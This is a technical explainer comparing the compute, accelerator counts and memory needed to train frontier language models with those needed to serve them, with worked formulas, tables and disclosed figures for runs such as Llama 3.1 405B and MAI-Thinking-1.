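# The compute needed to train a frontier AI model and to serve it, and what the difference means for a two-tier AI market

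## What training and serving a model involve

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers. A developer sets those numbers by training the model, which means having computers process an enormous amount of text and adjust the numbers as they go. The developer then runs the trained model for users, which is called serving or inference. Training and serving both use accelerators, which are chips for AI calculation, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time, and training one takes many accelerators.

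Training a frontier model can occupy around 100,000 accelerators, while one running installation of the finished model may need only about a hundred. These are order-of-magnitude figures, so the ratio in a given case might be a few hundred or several thousand. Even the low end suggests that a company that has paid for a training cluster could run its best model on a small group of machines, for its own staff and a few approved customers, and sell the public a weaker one.

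Versions of this idea are a few years old. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) expected companies to offer the public models that use less compute per answer and to keep stronger versions, which use more, off the mass market. Their reason was the cost of each answer, not the size of the training cluster. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests a similar outcome for business reasons alone, because a company with a narrow lead might do better to keep its best model to itself and sell products that run on it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disavowed that plan.

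The same figures also support the opposite reading. Dividing 100,000 by 100 shows that the training cluster has room for a thousand installations of the model it has just produced. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, makes the general point that once training is over, the same chips can run many copies at once. On that reading, an expensive training run leaves enough capacity to serve everyone. Which reading is right depends on what the training cluster is compared with, and choosing that comparison requires some knowledge of what the machines are doing.

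### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A model's parameters, or weights, are its learned numbers. Many recent models use only some of them at each step. Designers divide much of such a model into blocks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few experts for each piece of text. The parameters used for one piece of text are the model's active parameters, and its total parameters include those not in use. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, has about 700 billion total parameters and about 37 billion active ones, according to the chip designer Reiner Pope in a lecture for Dwarkesh Patel (*Reiner Pope*).

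Models process text in pieces called tokens, and a token is often only part of a word. Engineers measure the amount of calculation, called compute, in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Every accelerator has a peak speed in FLOP per second, and a real job reaches only a share of that peak, called its utilisation.

Measures of compute don't include memory, as Ord notes in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The number of active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic each token takes, but all the parameters have to fit in memory. A model can therefore need little arithmetic per token and still need many accelerators to hold it.

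A cluster is a set of accelerators on a common network. In Pope's description to Patel, a rack is a cabinet a few metres tall that typically holds about 64 accelerators. In Nvidia's current racks, each accelerator can reach every other over very fast links. Links out of the rack are about eight times slower, and a data centre may have thousands of racks.

### From pre-training to serving

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts each next token in a passage of text. The computer compares the predictions with the actual tokens and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right tokens more likely. Because the passage already exists in full, the accelerators can process all its tokens at once. Michael Gschwind writes in *AI: It's All About Inference Now* that this parallel work keeps the hardware busy enough to make training affordable. The result is a base model, which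 is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant.

In post-training, developers train the base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and they use reinforcement learning to make it better at solving problems. The model makes many attempts, called rollouts, at tasks whose results can often be checked, such as mathematics or programming. The developer's software scores the rollouts and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

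Reinforcement learning includes a large serving job, because producing a rollout is the same operation as answering a user. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes inference-at-deployment, which serves a request, from inference-during-training, which produces data for training models further.

Serving comes last and continues for as long as the model has users. The accelerators first process the whole prompt in a single pass. They then generate the output one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it, and each requires another pass through the active parameters. The system keeps intermediate results in a memory store called the KV cache to avoid repeating its work on earlier text. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of requests in progress. It often takes up more memory than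 anything else during serving, according to the Kempner Institute's *Deployment and Inference*, a handbook page for users of a Harvard computing cluster.

Generating tokens for one user at a time would waste most of the accelerators' computing capacity. The accelerators have to fetch the model's weights from memory at every step, which takes as long for one user as for many. Operators therefore process requests in batches. Pope told Patel that the economics can be a thousand times worse without batching. A larger batch raises total output but can slow down each user's answer.

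A replica is one complete running installation of a model. The hundred or so accelerators in the opening figures make up one replica, which many users share. Talk of "copies" of a model can obscure this sharing. Forethought repeats an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips from a training run could support "millions" of copies. A thousand replicas can amount to millions of copies only if a copy means one stream of work inside a batch.

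Ord told 80,000 Hours that pre-training is like sending an employee through school and university, and inference is like the time the employee then spends on a report for a client. More schooling and more hours on the job can both improve the report, but the employer pays for most of the schooling only once and pays for the hours with every new report.

### Why training needs tight links and serving does not

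All the accelerators in a pre-training run work on the same set of weights. Engineers commonly divide the cluster into groups, each with its own copy of the model, and give each group a different portion of the text. Each group calculates how the weights should change to fit its portion. The groups then combine these changes over the network and all apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. A long run repeats this cycle a very large number of times, and each time the faster groups must wait for the slowest before the next step can begin. The engineer Glenn Lockwood, in *System architecture*, calls this pattern the "bulk-synchronous nature of training".

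A slow network leaves expensive chips idle at every step, which is a strong reason to put them close together. A single failure can hold up the entire run, which is one reason very large runs are hard to operate. Lockwood (2026), who supported a giant supercomputer at Microsoft, calls the work "straight up painful" in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*. Developers believed that better models required better GPUs, so they ran their largest jobs on chips fresh from the production line that had been tested little. He doubts that the results were worth the trouble.

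The weights stay fixed during serving, so two replicas have no updates to exchange. One can run in Iowa and the other in Finland, and if one fails, the other keeps running. Forethought likewise says that training benefits greatly from having its chips in one data centre, while serving is much easier to spread across many places. Inference runs the model in one direction only, without calculating updates, and so needs "fewer compute resources and interconnects", according to a paper on data-centre power use that Lockwood quotes in notes on training and serving.

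Inside a replica, though, the links have to be very fast. When engineers spread a model's experts across the accelerators of one rack, any accelerator may have to send data to any other for each token. If they spread the same layer of experts over two racks, about half of that traffic has to cross the slower network between them, which Patel's guest calls a substantial bottleneck. Engineers can still use several racks by giving each one different layers of the model, since much less data then passes between racks. On a smaller scale, the Kempner Institute similarly advises its users to pack a job's GPUs into as few machines as possible. Both serving and pre-training therefore need fast links, but pre-training needs them across the whole cluster, while serving needs them only within each replica.

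Reinforcement learning falls between pre-training and serving in how tightly its accelerators must be linked. The accelerators that generate rollouts, the model's attempts at tasks, need updated weights from time to time and send back their results, but they do not have to synchronize with one another at every step. According to Lockwood's notes on MAI-Thinking-1, a Microsoft model, the larger group of GPUs generated rollouts and a smaller group updated the weights. A developer that uses a larger share of its training compute this way needs to do less of its training in one tightly linked cluster. Even pre-training can run across several sites, though it is then slower and takes more engineering work.

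### Three ways to compare training with serving

Someone who says that training is far bigger than serving may mean any of three things.

The cluster-to-replica ratio is the number of accelerators in the training cluster divided by the number in one replica. In the opening figures, it is about a thousand. The ratio depends on the model, the chips and how long the developer is willing to train, but not on the number of users.

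The gap is far wider when the compute of the whole training run is compared with that of one answer, measured in FLOP rather than chips. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a single inference takes roughly the square root of the training compute, so a model trained with a trillion trillion FLOP would use about a trillion FLOP per inference. For a language model, one inference is one pass, which produces one token. An answer may take thousands of passes, but that is still a minute fraction of the training compute. The fraction grows if a developer runs the model for longer on each question. Forethought points out that if every task takes a hundred times the compute, the same chips can handle only one hundredth as many tasks.

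Finally, the cluster-to-fleet ratio compares the training cluster with the serving fleet, meaning all the accelerators a company uses to serve its models to all users. The ratio falls as demand rises. *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, a forum post, disputes the assumption that a finished model comes with an almost unlimited supply of cheap copies. It cites a 2018 OpenAI report that most deep learning compute was already going to inference. Theory also suggests that training and inference compute should be roughly balanced. Developers can often reduce one by increasing the other, and if a tenfold reduction requires a tenfold increase, the formula in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives half of the total to each. That result concerns compute over a model's lifetime, so it applies only loosely to numbers of accelerators.

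An example with invented numbers shows how far the comparisons can diverge. A company trains a homework tutor on 1,000 accelerators for 90 days. One replica of the tutor runs on 10 accelerators, so the cluster-to-replica ratio is 100. The replica answers 50 pupils at once and takes 20 seconds per answer, so each answer uses four accelerator-seconds (10 × 20 ÷ 50). The training run used nearly eight billion accelerator-seconds, about two billion times as many as one answer.

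On a weekday evening 5,000 pupils ask for help at the same moment. The company now needs 100 replicas, or 1,000 accelerators, exactly as many as it used for training. Other levels of demand give other results:

| Pupils asking at once | Replicas needed | Accelerators in the fleet | Cluster-to-replica ratio | Cluster-to-fleet ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
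| 5,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

The tutor and its replica are the same in every row. With 50 pupils, the company has 990 accelerators to spare once training ends. With 5,000, it can just meet demand by using the whole training cluster for serving, which leaves nothing to train the next tutor on. With 50,000, it owns a tenth of the accelerators it needs, so it must buy or rent more, make pupils wait, or give most of them a smaller model.

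## The arithmetic of the gap

Two short formulas give the approximate compute that a model needs in training and in use. Villalobos and Atkinson use both:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
>
> serving compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

For a model with experts, only the active parameters count.

The 2 counts the multiplication and addition done for each active weight as a token passes through the model. The weight multiplies one number, and the result is added to a running sum. Training starts with the same forward pass, then adds a backward pass that traces the prediction error back through the model. *Token economics* (2026), a set of notes on Reiner Pope's lecture, splits the backward pass into two equal jobs. The first is to calculate how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, to determine how to adjust the weights. The second is to calculate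 how the error depends on the inputs to each layer, so that the calculation can continue to the layer before. Each job takes another multiplication and addition per weight, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per weight and the whole training step takes 6.

### From the model to the training cluster

A hypothetical model has 2 trillion total parameters, of which 200 billion are active for each token. Training it on 100 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁴, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

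The numbers are round, but they are close to outsiders' guesses about real frontier models. Pope suggested to Patel that such a model might have around 100 billion active parameters, perhaps somewhat more. Patel had heard a figure of 150 trillion training tokens, which he called "not well-cited".

Suppose that each accelerator has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* gives a similar figure, 9.89 × 10¹⁴, for Nvidia's H100, which many companies have used for both training and serving. The same article puts utilisation in training at 30–50%. At 40%, the middle of that range, each accelerator does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. A single accelerator would need about 9,500 years to train the model, while a cluster of 100,000 would need about 35 days.

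A developer willing to wait longer could do the same training run with fewer accelerators, about 39,000 over 90 days or about 19,000 over half a year. The size of a training cluster therefore depends on how soon the developer wants to finish as well as on the size of the model. Utilisation matters less within the usual range. The cluster of 100,000 would take 46 days at 30% and 28 days at 50%. A very large cluster may also lose more time to failures and waiting than a small one, so 40% utilisation may be too optimistic for the 35-day schedule.

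### Where the formulas fail

Both formulas leave out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the text before it. Attention takes more arithmetic as that text gets longer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) adds a term for it, proportional to the context length, the number of layers and the number of attention heads, which make these comparisons in parallel.

It is less clear how soon the extra term matters. Pope told Patel that it grows so slowly that it becomes noticeable only at around a million tokens or more. Epoch AI's energy estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4o suggest that it matters much earlier. A query with 10,000 tokens of input takes about 2.5 watt-hours, and one with 100,000 tokens takes almost 40. Ten times the text therefore takes roughly sixteen times the energy, while the simple formula predicts about ten. The estimate assumes that OpenAI uses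 no special method for long inputs, but Epoch AI thinks that Google almost certainly uses one for models that read a million tokens or more. The simple formula is safe to use for short conversations but could be well off for a model that reads whole books or large programs.

Reinforcement learning needs a different multiplier. Generating a rollout takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and training on it brings the total to 6. Because developers may not train on every rollout, Pope puts the average between 2 and 6. Accelerators also run less efficiently when generating rollouts, so the FLOP count understates how long this stage occupies them. Pope guesses that companies spend about equally on pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving, and calls this a heuristic. If he is right, reinforcement learning would occupy the invented model's cluster for roughly another 35 days.

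### The training run against one token

The invented model needs 2 × 200 billion, or 4 × 10¹¹, FLOP to write one token. A reply of 500 tokens, about 400 words, takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The training run used as much compute as 600 billion such replies.

Training a model takes as much compute as generating three times the number of tokens it was trained on, because the parameter count cancels when the training formula is divided by the serving formula. For the invented model, that is 300 trillion tokens. A model ten times as large, trained on the same text, would have the same ratio.

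Villalobos and Atkinson propose estimating the compute for a single inference as the square root of the training compute, which avoids needing the details of the model. They base this rule on a plot of language models published since 2012, drawn from Epoch AI's 2022 data. The points lie near the rule's line, with "significant variability" that they do not quantify. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, fits well. Its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and a single inference takes about 3 × 10¹¹. The square root of the training figure is 5.5 × 10¹¹, less than twice the actual figure for inference.

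The rule worked because, when developers increase the training text in proportion to the parameters, training compute grows with the square of the parameter count, while compute per token grows in proportion to the count. The two formulas imply that the rule overstates compute per token by a factor of √(1.5r), where r is the number of training tokens per active parameter. GPT-3 had about two training tokens per parameter, so the error was small.

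The Chinchilla guideline recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter for minimising training compute alone, and at that ratio the rule's prediction is already about five times too high. Developers now train on far more tokens per parameter. The invented model has 500 per active parameter, and the rule predicts 1.1 × 10¹³ FLOP per token for it, which is 27 times the true figure.

A developer may have good reason to go so far past the Chinchilla guideline. Training on more text improves a model without increasing the compute needed to run it, whereas adding active parameters increases the compute needed for every token it generates. The more a company expects to serve a model, the more it gains from training a smaller one for longer, which widens the gap between the compute used for the training run and for a single answer.

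### How much memory a replica needs

A replica of the invented model needs enough memory for all 2 trillion parameters, which take 4 terabytes at two bytes each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 50 H100s. If the operator sets aside the same amount of memory for the KV cache, the replica needs 100.

The amount of room the cache needs depends on what users are doing, so equal room is only a convenient assumption. In Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, the cache for an 8,000-token prompt takes up 280 megabytes. At that rate, 4 terabytes would hold about 14,000 such prompts, far more than one replica could serve at a reasonable speed, but only about 900 prompts of 128,000 tokens. A service for short chats could probably manage with 60 accelerators, while one for long documents or programming might need all 100.

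Spreading the model's layers over more racks doesn't avoid the problem. Each accelerator then holds the cache for fewer layers, but the operator must keep more requests in progress so that no rack sits idle. Pope showed Patel that the two effects cancel exactly, so each accelerator holds fewer weights but the same amount of cache.

Lower precision greatly reduces the number of accelerators a replica needs. At one byte per weight, the weights fill 25 accelerators, and equal room for the cache brings the total to 50. Newer chips also reduce the number because they have more memory. Epoch AI's memory figures for two Nvidia racks, each with 72 accelerators, work out to about 186 gigabytes per accelerator for the GB200 and 288 for the GB300. The table compares the replicas with the two training clusters calculated above, again with as much room for the cache as for the weights.

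| Accelerator in the replica | Bytes per weight | Accelerators in one replica | Ratio to a cluster of 100,000 (35 days) | Ratio to a cluster of 39,000 (90 days) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| H100, 80 GB | 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 390 |
| H100, 80 GB | 1 | 50 | 2,000 | 780 |
| GB200, 186 GB | 2 | 43 | 2,300 | 910 |
| GB200, 186 GB | 1 | 22 | 4,500 | 1,800 |
| GB300, 288 GB | 2 | 28 | 3,600 | 1,400 |
| GB300, 288 GB | 1 | 14 | 7,100 | 2,800 |

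The ratio runs from about 400 to about 7,000 for a single model. The higher values come partly from comparing a replica on new chips with a training cluster of old ones, but a developer with GB200s would train on them too. If GB200s were two and a half times as fast at training as the older chips, the 35-day run would need 40,000 of them, and the ratio with two-byte weights would be 930, close to its starting value. Larger memory reduces the number of chips in a replica, and faster arithmetic reduces the number in the training cluster, so the ratio changes only if one improves more than the other.

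Writing out the whole calculation shows what else affects it:

> cluster = 6 × active parameters × training tokens ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × training time)
>
> replica = 2 × bytes per weight × total parameters ÷ memory per accelerator

The 2 in the second line is the equal allowance for the cache. Doubling both the active and the total parameters doubles the cluster and the replica, so the ratio stays at 1,000. Doubling the training text doubles only the cluster. Adding experts without increasing the active parameters enlarges only the replica. With 4 trillion total parameters and still 200 billion active, the replica would need 200 accelerators and the ratio would fall to 500. The cluster is therefore so much larger than the replica because the developer wants to process an enormous amount of text within a few weeks or months, not because the model is large.

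Memory sets only a lower limit on the size of a replica. An operator may add accelerators to make answers come faster, since each one then reads a smaller share of the weights. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates the limit to this speedup. The accelerators have to exchange results several times in every layer, and they wait longer for one another as their number grows. Beyond a certain size, adding more makes the model slower. In Erdil's simplified calculation for a large model without experts, each token takes about three times as much accelerator time at the fastest setting as at the cheapest.

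### How fast a replica can write

Utilisation is much lower in serving than in training. At 10% utilisation, the invented model's 100 accelerators perform 10¹⁶ useful FLOP per second. Each token takes 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the replica generates about 25,000 tokens per second, enough for fifty 500-token replies. Over a day, it generates about 2.2 billion tokens.

The 10% utilisation figure is Epoch AI's estimate from early 2025, based partly on a comparison of prices. Llama 3.1 405B is an open model that any hosting company can offer, so competition should keep prices near cost. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour and running at full speed could generate a million Llama tokens for 22 cents. Hosts charged $3.50 on average, sixteen times as much. If they made no profit and had no expenses besides chips, that would imply a utilisation of about 6%. About 10% is therefore a sensible but rough estimate.

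Utilisation is so low because the accelerators spend most of their time fetching numbers from memory. An H100 can read about 3.3 terabytes a second, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's paper, so the whole replica can read 330 terabytes a second. If it served one request at a time, it would take 1.2 milliseconds per token to read the 200 billion active parameters, which occupy 0.4 terabytes. The arithmetic on those parameters would take 4 microseconds at peak speed, so the accelerators would be calculating for only about one three-hundredth of the time.

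Batching shares that reading among many requests, but small batches save less in a model with experts, because different tokens need different experts. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst (not the Patel who interviewed Pope), made this point about GPT-4, which he estimated at 1.8 trillion parameters, in *Compute & System Design for Next Generation Frontier Models* (2024). In a reasonably large batch, the requests together need almost every expert, so the system has to read all the weights at each step. For the invented model, this takes 12 milliseconds, whether the batch contains a hundred requests or a thousand.

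Erdil puts the trade-off into a formula. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so a step takes as long as the slower of the two. For a model with experts, the formula becomes:

> time per step = the larger of (bytes of all weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × active parameters × batch size ÷ peak speed)

In small batches, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so another request adds almost nothing to the time. Once the batch is large enough that the arithmetic takes longer, another request slows down all the others without lowering the cost per token. As a simple estimate, Pope puts this crossover at about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. The 300 comes from the chips' speed of arithmetic relative to their speed of reading, which he says has stayed fairly stable over several generations of Nvidia hardware. The invented model has ten times as many total parameters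 as active ones, so its crossover comes at about 3,000 requests.

| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second in total | Tokens per second for each user | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.2 ms | 825 | 825 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 12 ms | 8,250 | 83 | 3% |
| 500 | 12 ms | 41,000 | 83 | 17% |
| 3,000 | 12 ms | 248,000 | 83 | 99% |
| 6,000 | 24 ms | 250,000 | 42 | 100% |

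In this idealised version, a token written for a lone user costs 300 times as much as one written in a full batch. Dylan Patel estimated the difference at 10 to 100 times, without specifying the model or hardware. Pope's figure of 1,000 is higher largely because his equations assume that even a lone request requires reading all the weights. The estimates range from 10 to 1,000 times, but a dedicated replica for each user looks unaffordable under any of them.

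The table leaves out the KV cache, which the system also reads at every step. Batching cannot reduce this reading, because each request has its own cache. The table also leaves out network delays and software inefficiency. Epoch AI estimated these losses by fitting its own calculation to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier version of the same open model. The chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. With the same losses, a step of the invented model would take about 45 milliseconds instead of 12. It would then need about 1,100 requests in progress to write 25,000 tokens a second, and each user would receive about 22 tokens a second. The assumed 10% utilisation is therefore plausible for a busy replica, but not certain.

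Processing a prompt is much more efficient than generating an answer, because the hardware reads the model's weights from memory once for all the prompt's tokens. Prices reflect this, and output tokens have often cost three to five times as much as input tokens. Pope takes a fivefold difference as a sign that, when a model generates text, reading from memory takes about five times as long as the arithmetic.

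One way operators use the idle arithmetic capacity is chunked prefill, in which the system processes new prompts while it waits for the weights it needs to generate output. In Epoch AI's example, a GB200 rack runs Kimi K2.6 for users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. Processing the prompts uses so much of the spare capacity that larger batches stop helping at around 870 users. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the limit falls to 130.

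Another method, speculative decoding, uses a small model to guess the next few tokens and the large model to check them all in one pass. Each correct guess saves a reading of the large model's weights, and Epoch AI finds that this can double the speed at no extra cost. It saves no arithmetic, which is another reason the FLOP formula is a poor guide to how many tokens a replica can generate. With both methods, and after allowing for losses in real systems, the rack in the Kimi example generates about 400,000 tokens a second. The rack has sixteen times the output of the invented replica and uses fewer accelerators, but its model is smaller, the weights take up half a byte each, and the chips are newer.

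If the developer used its whole training cluster for serving, a thousand replicas of the hypothetical model would generate about 2.2 trillion tokens a day. They would need 139 days to use as much compute as the 35-day training run, because the same chips do only a quarter as much useful arithmetic per day when serving.

Low demand makes each token more expensive. A replica that handled only 20 requests at a time would still have to read most of the weights at every step. Each step would take nearly as long as with 1,100 requests, so the cost per token would be about fifty times as high. A developer that reserved a model for a few approved users would face that cost unless those users ran many tasks at once.

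## How many accelerators training runs have used

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs at one of its Stargate data-centre sites, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Developers usually disclose less. They may name the chip or the site but not the number of accelerators used.

OpenAI never published how many accelerators it used to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Outsiders have put the number at 10,000 or 20,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, and the training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 A100s would take about six months to do this training and 20,000 would take about three, so the rumoured compute is compatible with either count.

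Meta disclosed more about Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. The training run used roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and about 16,000 H100s, two-thirds of the 24,000 in Meta's cluster. At 40% utilisation, that would take about 70 days.

xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 in 2025 at Colossus, its site in Memphis. Colossus opened in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s and had about 200,000 accelerators by the time of Grok 4. xAI advertised the whole cluster when it launched Grok 4, but a single job may never have used all of it.

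The figure for Astra is more reliable. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs" in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). His remark implies that none of OpenAI's earlier runs used more than about 100,000 GPUs, including the run for GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 and withdrew that summer.

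Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the same number in a post on X, but his wording could also mean 100,000 racks, and PC Gamer read it that way. Each rack holds 72 GPUs. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs, far more than any training cluster ever described, while 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks. Brockman's remark confirms that the number refers to GPUs. Huang is not an independent source, since Nvidia sold the chips and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026.

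"More than 100,000" is a minimum, and OpenAI did not publish an exact count, duration or FLOP total. No other closed frontier model of 2026 appears to have even a published minimum. For two of OpenAI's earlier 2026 models, outsiders know the type of chip but not the number. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex entirely on Nvidia GB200s, as Lockwood notes in *GTC 2026 recap* (2026). It also used GB200s for GPT-5.5, at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, according to CalcSnippets' *OpenAI's 10GW Compute Push*, a second-hand account of an OpenAI announcement.

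The best-documented recent run, which trained Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1, was much smaller. The model's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), covers the hardware, training text and utilisation. An earlier Microsoft model, MAI-1, used about 15,000 H100s, according to Lockwood's notes on both models.

| Model | Accelerators in the run | Chip | Duration | Training FLOP | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
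| GPT-4 (2023) | 10,000 or 20,000 | A100 | Not published | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimates | Rumoured |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | About 16,000 | H100 | About 70 days | About 4 × 10²⁵ | Meta | Count disclosed, duration calculated |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | At most about 100,000 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Brockman, in PC Gamer | Inferred |
| Grok 3 (2025) | Not published; 100,000–200,000 on site | Mostly H100 | Not published | Not published | xAI | Site disclosed |
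| Grok 4 (2025) | Not published; about 200,000 on site | Several Nvidia types | Not published | Not published | xAI | Site disclosed |
| MAI-1 (2025) | About 15,000 | H100 | Not published | Not published | Lockwood, citing Microsoft | Disclosed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | Not published | GB200 | Not published | Not published | Lockwood | Chip disclosed |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Not published | GB200 | Not published | Not published | CalcSnippets | Chip disclosed |
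| MAI-Thinking-1 (2026), pre-training | 8,192 | GB200 | About 510 hours, 459 of them productive | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | Microsoft AI and Lockwood | Count disclosed, duration and FLOP calculated |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | More than 100,000 | Grace Blackwell (GB200 or similar) | Not published | Not published | Axios and The Next Web | Minimum disclosed |

The counts are hard to compare across rows because newer chips are faster. Microsoft AI puts the peak speed of a GB200 at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about two and a half times that of an H100. The cluster for MAI-Thinking-1 therefore had nearly 40% more peak speed than the one for MAI-1, with little more than half as many chips. 100,000 GB200s have the same peak speed as about 250,000 H100s.

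### MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-Thinking-1 has 962 billion total parameters and 34.7 billion active ones. Microsoft trained its base model on 30 trillion tokens, then on another 3.55 trillion with more weight on science, mathematics and code. The first stage used about 860 tokens per active parameter. Microsoft AI says its main runs typically use 500 to 1,000, to produce a more compact model for heavy use.

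The main run took place on a single cluster at one site. Microsoft had built its first prototypes on H100s, then moved to 4,096 GB200s and doubled that number for the fourth of the model's five versions. The engineers used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the others as spares. At that rate, 8,192 GPUs take up 128 racks, which hold 9,216. The engineers also left several racks out of large jobs because tests before the run had found too many faulty machines in them.

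Lockwood inferred the often-repeated duration of 459 hours from two figures in the technical report. The cluster spent 90% of its time on productive training, and the overhead was 51 hours. If 51 hours was a tenth of the total, the run lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks, and 459 of those hours were productive. Of the lost time, 18 hours came from slower running, caused by network trouble, failing hardware, memory shortages and the saving of checkpoints, which are copies of the model to restart from. Another 14 hours were lost while the job was stopped, and 6.5 hours went to repeating work after restarts.

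Lockwood also gives a speed of 2.2 million tokens per GPU per second, which is a thousand times too high. The correct calculation is:

> 30 trillion tokens ÷ (8,192 GPUs × 459 hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 2,200 tokens per GPU per second

The whole cluster processed about 18 million tokens a second. A single GB200 would have to run at more than 180 times its peak speed to process 2.2 million a second.

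The training formula gives 6 × (34.7 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²), or 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 459 hours, that is a utilisation of 18%, close to the roughly 20% that Microsoft AI reports. The small difference is expected because Microsoft's count includes attention, which the formula leaves out.

Even 20% is well below the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers usual for training. Mixture-of-experts models have to send a lot of data between accelerators, which makes high utilisation harder to reach. Microsoft also gave up some speed so that two runs with the same settings and hardware would produce identical models. If other large mixture-of-experts models train at 20%, training the hypothetical 2-trillion-parameter model on 100,000 accelerators would take 70 days instead of 35.

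In a benchmark, NVIDIA reports training DeepSeek V3 at 1,648 trillion FLOP per second on each of its newer GB300s, compared with the roughly 500 trillion that each of Microsoft's GB200s sustained. DeepSeek V3 has about as many active parameters as Microsoft's model. At NVIDIA's reported speed, about 2,300 GB300s could have done the same pre-training in the same 459 hours. A vendor's benchmark of its own hardware is a poor guide to three weeks of production work, but it shows how much the number of accelerators needed depends on the chip and the software.

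After pre-training, Microsoft used reinforcement learning to make three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for programming with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model on the specialists' outputs and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning.

The largest reinforcement learning job used 4,096 GPUs to generate rollouts and 768 to update the weights, according to Lockwood. The total, 4,864, was about 60% of the number used in pre-training. The GPUs generating rollouts, 84% of the total, were technically serving the model.

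Several of Microsoft's choices affected how much work the rollout group did. The engineers first limited each rollout to 8,000 tokens and raised the limit in stages to 128,000 as the model improved. The software had the model attempt each problem a few times and dropped the problem if the model succeeded too often or too rarely. Otherwise, it generated a full set of attempts and checked the success rate again. Microsoft therefore generated many rollouts that never changed the model, which Pope's estimate for reinforcement learning allows for.

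The MAI-Thinking-1 record is detailed, but it is a weak guide to the size of the largest runs. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* describes the model as medium-sized, and pre-training it took only about a twentieth of the compute assumed for the invented model. Even so, the training cluster was nearly 400 times the size of a replica, which would need about 21 GB200s by the earlier memory formula with two bytes per weight.

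### The size of a site and the size of a run

Reports about AI data centres often give much larger numbers than any in the table. Colossus 2, the successor to xAI's first site, contains 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. Lockwood writes that Microsoft is building several data centres to its 450-megawatt Fairwater design, which connects "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs on one network, and that Amazon's Rainier has nearly half a million of the company's own Trainium2 chips for training future Anthropic models.

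These figures describe what a company has installed or plans to install. A single site can run many jobs at once, including experiments, reinforcement learning and serving. Microsoft developed MAI-Thinking-1 on a mix of H100s, GB200s and GB300s, and scheduled long pre-training runs alongside evaluations and other work. Before the final run, it also trained a series of smaller models to test the design, the smallest with 365 million active parameters. The count of 8,192 excludes the smaller models, the evaluations and the other work.

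A training run can also use more accelerators than one site holds. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres, and Microsoft intends to use its Fairwater sites together in the same way. The number of accelerators at one site is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for the size of a training run.

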